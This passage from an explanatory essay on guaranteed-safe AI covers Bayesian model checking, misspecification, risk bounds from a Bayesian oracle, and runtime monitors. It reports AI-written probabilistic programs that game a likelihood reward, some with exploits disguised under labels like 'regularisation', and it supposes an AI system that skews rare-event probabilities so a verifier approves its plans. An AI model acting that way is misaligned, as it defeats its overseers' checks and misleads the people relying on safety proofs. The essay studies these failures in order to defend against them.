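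The logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0, but 106 of about 34,600 valid programs scored above 0, and 17 of them reached the maximum score of 20. One exploit multiplied every weight by about 10,000. Others had labels such as "regularisation", the name of a legitimate statistical technique, so a reader who trusted the label would have missed them.

Exploits were still a small minority when training ended. In a second experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote Stan programs that fit a line to data. One program added the squares of its own prediction errors to its score, so worse predictions raised the score. It scored 1,842, compared with an average of −2.9. However, the share of exploits did not clearly increase during training, and the model settled on a narrow range of ordinary programs. The experiments show that such exploits are easy to find, but not that training on this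 reward inevitably makes them dominant. Earlier research cited in the paper found that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flawed rewards, so larger models may exploit this one more often.

### A language that rules it out

The paper's remedy is a small language with three restrictions:

- A program must observe each data point exactly once and can't use its value beforehand.
- It can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
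- It can observe data only under proper distributions, whose probabilities add up to 1.

The main theorem is that Z(y) sums to 1 over all possible data y for every program in this language. For two data points, the first `observe` contributes a proper distribution for y₁, and the second contributes a proper distribution for y₂ given y₁. Summing the second distribution over y₂ gives 1 for each y₁, and summing the first over y₁ then gives 1. The full proof extends this argument to branches and random choices.

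This means that, on fresh data from the true process, a program's average score is a constant minus the KL divergence of the program's distribution from the true one. Raising the average score therefore brings the two distributions closer together. The theorem covers an idealised language without recursion, so it doesn't apply to programs like Program B.

SafePyMC brings some of these restrictions to PyMC. It inspects a model before inference and rejects added score terms, custom densities, and observations that don't come from the supplied data. In a test, it rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the one ordinary program. The test was rather easy, because the researchers chose the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to block them all. One ordinary program is also little evidence of how often SafePyMC rejects good models.

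Another program from the training runs used the observed flips to set the probability of heads, then "predicted" those same flips. It gives probability 1 to whatever data it receives, so its total is 8 and its score is 0, the best a proper model can achieve. SafePyMC's three rules don't seem to cover this trick, but the safe language doesn't allow it. Python code can change almost anything while it runs, so no check of this kind can be complete for PyMC.

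Stan is easier to restrict. SafeStan, a modified version of Stan's compiler, requires a program to observe each protected data variable exactly once and give every parameter one proper prior. It bans `target +=`, so it would reject the Stan version of Program A, which uses that command to add up the icy and dry cases. The engineer could replace the sum with `warning ~ bernoulli(0.1 + 0.7 * r)`, which has the same meaning. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% needed at most minor changes like this. Adding proper priors and a built-in command for mixtures would raise that to a projected 79.5%.

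During training, the researchers also translated each PyMC program into Stan and checked it with a lightweight version of SafeStan, which penalised 3 of 4,800 programs. A cruder text filter penalised five more for mentioning `pm.Potential` in comments. None of the 218 programs sampled from training with these checks failed the normalisation test, compared with 11 of 961 from training without any checks. At the failure rate without checks, 218 programs would include no failures about 8% of the time by chance, so the theorem supports SafeStan much more strongly than this experiment does.

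### Normalised but false

None of these restrictions makes a program true. An AI system could change the probability of a collision on ice in Program A from 0.1 to 0.001. The probabilities would still sum to 1, and the score would stay the same because the data consist only of a warning. The verifier would accept the changed program, but the prior probability of a collision for a robot that always crosses would fall from 0.028 to 0.0082. More data on ice and warnings would never reveal the change. Statistical checks of fit could help only if the data included crossings on ice.

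This seems to me the most serious limit of the remedy, because a safety proof is often about events too rare to appear in the training data. If the same AI system writes the model and benefits when the verifier approves its plans, it also has the most reason to distort the probabilities of those events. People, or a separate system with its own sources, have to check those probabilities.

People can review a readable program, but reading takes time. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a million-line model would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and the AI system might then revise the model. Understanding each part may not be enough to understand the whole. A reader can follow a single OneLife law, but its effect depends on its weight and on every other law that applies at the same time. In CASSANDRA, people can read the graph but not the neural networks behind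 its arrows.

Automatic checks like SafeStan shorten the review because reviewers don't have to search for hidden bonuses. A verifier can shorten it further by working out which numbers affect its conclusion. For the robot that waits after a warning, for example, reviewers don't have to check the frequency of ice.

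## How can one tell that the model does not fit the world?

A reviewer can spot a probability that looks wrong, but a plausible number can be wrong too. The other way to find mistakes is to compare the program with data. Statisticians have a routine for this, which *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) divides into building a model, inferring its unknowns, and checking and improving it. They also compare several models, partly to understand each one better, and expect some of the models they fit to turn out hopelessly wrong.

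The newest version of this advice is a book, which Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) as a flexible framework rather than a checklist. According to *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), the book relies more on informative priors and experiments with simulated data than their earlier textbook did.

### Checking Program A against a log

The first check, called a prior predictive check, comes before fitting. The engineer runs the program forwards and judges whether the simulated data look plausible. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends a prior whose simulated data vary more widely than the observed data, since a prior that imitates one dataset too closely may leave out other real possibilities.

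Program A gives a warning with probability 0.24 at each crossing. In 100 crossings it predicts 24 warnings, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.24 × 0.76), or about 4.3. Suppose the robot's log shows 40. That is about 3.7 standard deviations too many, and if Program A were right, only about one log in 3,500 would contain 40 or more. Something is wrong with the program, but the count alone doesn't show what:

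| Possible explanation | Collision probability if the robot always crosses |
|---|---|
| The road is icy 43% of the time, not 20% | 0.049 |
| The sensor warns on 30% of dry crossings, not 10% | 0.028 |
| Ice lasts all day, and the robot made ten crossings on each of ten days | 0.028 |

The last explanation keeps all of Program A's probabilities and drops only the assumption that crossings are independent. A few icy days can then produce many warnings, so the standard deviation rises to 9.4 and 40 warnings are not surprising.

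To choose between the two explanations, the engineer needs data for which they predict different results. If someone inspects the road after each of 20 warnings, the first explanation predicts ice about 17 times and the second about 8 times.

The second kind of check, the posterior predictive check, comes after fitting. As *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes it, the engineer simulates new data from the fitted model and sees whether the real data look typical of them. Suppose the engineer makes the frequency of ice unknown, as in the Stan version of Program A. Fitting the model to the log raises the estimate from 0.2 to about 0.39, and the model then predicts 37 warnings. The observed total now passes the check, but this is weak evidence for the model because the engineer fitted it to that total.

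A better check uses a feature of the data not used to fit the model, such as how often the sensor switches between warning and silence on consecutive crossings. If crossings are independent, 40 warnings among 100 crossings should give about 48 switches, with a standard deviation of 4.8. A log with only 25 switches would be strong evidence that ice persists between crossings, however common it is overall.

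Revising a model after such a check uses the same data twice, so the revised model may fit that log better than it fits the road. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* suggests extending the model cautiously, keeping it centred on the previous version, and looking for single measurements with a large influence. An engineer who wants to base a proof on the revised model could also set aside part of the log for a final check.

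An automated version of this routine can easily leave out the comparison with reality. Five of Kanda and colleagues' seven diagnostics for AI-written programs concern the sampler, and the other two concern whether an estimate of predictive accuracy is reliable and finite, so a program that predicts 24 warnings when there were 40 could pass all seven.

### Numbers that ordinary data cannot test

A log of warnings can't show whether the probability of a collision on ice is 0.1, as Program A assumes. But the safety claim depends on that probability, since a robot that always crosses meets the cap of 0.02 only if the probability is at most 0.06.

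Even a long record of crossings may include too few icy ones to estimate the probability of a collision on ice. The human operator described earlier would make only about 27 icy crossings in 1,000. The chance that none of the 27 ends in a collision is 6% if the true probability of a collision on ice is 0.1, and 97% if it is 0.001. A record with no collisions therefore favours the lower figure, but at 95% confidence it rules out only probabilities above about 0.105.

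Showing that the probability is at most 0.06 would take 49 icy crossings without a collision. An engineer could run these on a test track with a dummy. No one can run such tests for an accident that must not happen even once, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of tyre grip and a physical model that connects grip to collisions and must itself be checked.

### What happens when every candidate is false

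A model is misspecified when no setting of its unknowns matches the process that produced the data. Bayesian updating doesn't detect this, because it only compares those settings with one another.

Suppose the road is icy 20% of the time, as in the original Program A, but the engineer considers only two possibilities, 10% and 40%, and thinks them equally likely. They predict warnings at 17% and 38% of crossings, and the true rate is 24%. After n crossings, the log odds in favour of candidate A over candidate B are roughly

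$$n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth} \,\|\, B) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth} \,\|\, A)\big].$$

The divergence from the truth is 0.016 for the 10% candidate and 0.044 for the 40% candidate. After 1,000 crossings, the log odds are about 28.6, so the posterior odds are nearly three trillion to one in favour of 10%. Under that candidate, a robot that always crosses has a collision probability of 0.019 and passes, but the true probability is 0.028. The engine has computed the posterior correctly, yet the engineer is almost certain of a false theory under which an unsafe robot appears safe.

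A posterior predictive check would catch this mistake. The winning candidate predicts 170 warnings in 1,000 crossings, and the observed 240 is almost six standard deviations away. Letting the frequency take any value between 0 and 1 would also have worked, but only because the mistake was in the frequency.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. It may not settle on one of them, as Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). For example, suppose a coin is fair and the only candidates give it a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Both are equally far from the truth, so the log odds between them follow a random walk. After 10,000 flips, the log odds are typically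 around 40 in favour of one candidate, which gives it nearly all the posterior probability, but the favoured candidate will keep changing if the flips continue long enough.

The posterior can also fail to concentrate on the closest candidate. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated points. About half the points had a random horizontal position and a height of 0 plus noise, and the rest lay exactly at (0, 0). The best available curve was the flat line at 0, and the prior gave it substantial weight. But the models wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. As the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) caused this failure, and because they lay exactly on the flat line, a search for outliers would have found nothing.

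A mixture of bad curves can predict low noise in one place and high noise in another, which no single candidate can do. It therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, even though it predicts the heights less accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen note that it is still unclear how often this happens with real data.

Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the weight of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

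$$\text{posterior}_\eta \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times \text{weight}^{\,\eta}.$$

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. The SafeBayes method sets η from the data. For one set of 100 points, it set η to about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary updating. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse.

Tempering doesn't add the truth to the list of candidates. In the ice example, η = 0.1 cuts the odds after 1,000 crossings from trillions to 1 to about 17 to 1, but they return to trillions to 1 after 10,000. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson's coarsened posterior avoids this by conditioning on the model's data being close to the real data rather than equal to it. In practice, η shrinks as the data grow, so the evidence never counts for more than, say, 100 crossings. The odds would never go far above 17 to 1, although they would still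 favour the wrong candidate.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A verifier could check what the most pessimistic plausible theory predicts, rather than trusting the leading one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound the risk of each action an AI system proposes.

Suppose three theories remain after the data:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
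|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The average prediction is 0.0057, which looks safe but could be 50 times too low if C is true. Bengio and colleagues' method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. The method drops C at α = 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.02, but keeps it at α = 0.005, which raises the bound to 0.3.

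Their theorem gives the right size for α. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever, so the bound holds at every step. The proof uses the same kind of argument as barrier certificates. If the data come from the true theory, one divided by its posterior probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows 20-fold is at most 1/20. A true theory that starts at 0.01 stays above 0.0005 with probability at least 95%. The data don't have to be independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that holds from some step onward, but the theorem doesn't identify that step.

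One test of the method used a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and too high a reward causes an explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The game has 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the agent earns little.

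The true theory was always one of the 1,024, and the theorem also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, because π must be above 0. In the ice example, π is 0. Before any data arrive, both candidates are in the set and the bound on the collision probability is 0.046, which is above the true 0.028. After 1,000 crossings, the 40% candidate has a posterior probability of less than one in a trillion. Unless α is even smaller, the method drops this candidate and the bound falls to 0.019, so the additional data have pushed the bound below the true probability.

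Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that when the prior does not include the true theory, the posterior moves towards the closest theories it does include. They list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial theories, which would remove the need for a prior that includes a complete and correct model of the world. They also list the problems of limiting excessive caution and allowing for errors in the estimated posterior, which an AI system might learn to exploit.

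### A proof about the model is not a proof about the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that nobody can model the most serious risks well enough for a proof to mean much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, for example, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving biological designs harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, along with its own uncertainty. To show that a virus can't infect people, for instance, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, and reject the virus if one might. They wouldn't have to simulate a human body. This test would also block some useful gene therapies.

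Such a model is easier to write than an exact one, but the claim that it leaves nothing out is still a claim about the world. If a virus can enter cells by a route that the model omits, the proof still succeeds. Ammann limits the approach to areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots. That restriction seems right, and it excludes many of the settings that worry the critics.

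A second way to tell is to monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitor to be able to hand control to a trustworthy backup, because switching off the controller could be dangerous, for example in a moving car. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier looks at least two steps ahead and only has to show that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover.

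The proof holds only if the model fits the world, and a monitor tests whether it does, so the two are useful together. One critic commented under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", since the proof depends on the model.

Signs of a misfit are more useful if they appear before the harm does. Suppose a monitor for Program A uses Wald's sequential test, multiplying its score by 0.40/0.24 after each warning and by 0.60/0.76 after each silence, and raises the alarm when the score reaches 1,000. If the model is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the robot runs. If the true warning rate is 40%, the alarm comes after about 110 crossings. If extra ice is the cause, a robot that always crosses will have had about five collisions by then,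 compared with the three that the model predicted. If the model is wrong only about the probability of a collision on ice, the warnings look normal, so this monitor can't detect the error.

The third reply is to discount the guarantee for possible error, using Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance ε of 0.001 per step and 1,000 steps, this is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

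If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the robot has been running for less than two minutes. The figure of 0.37 is a lower bound, and the real probability of safety may be much higher because many modelling errors do no harm. But a bound that low can't support a safety case. A lower bound of 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and showing that at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 error-free steps in conditions like those the robot will face.

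The formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the floor is 1 − nε, which is 0 in this example.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the system for a short period and verifying it again before the next. For a period of ten steps at the same error rate, the lower bound is 0.99. Over 100 such periods in a row, the bound falls back to 0.37 unless the monitor or new data reduce the error rate.
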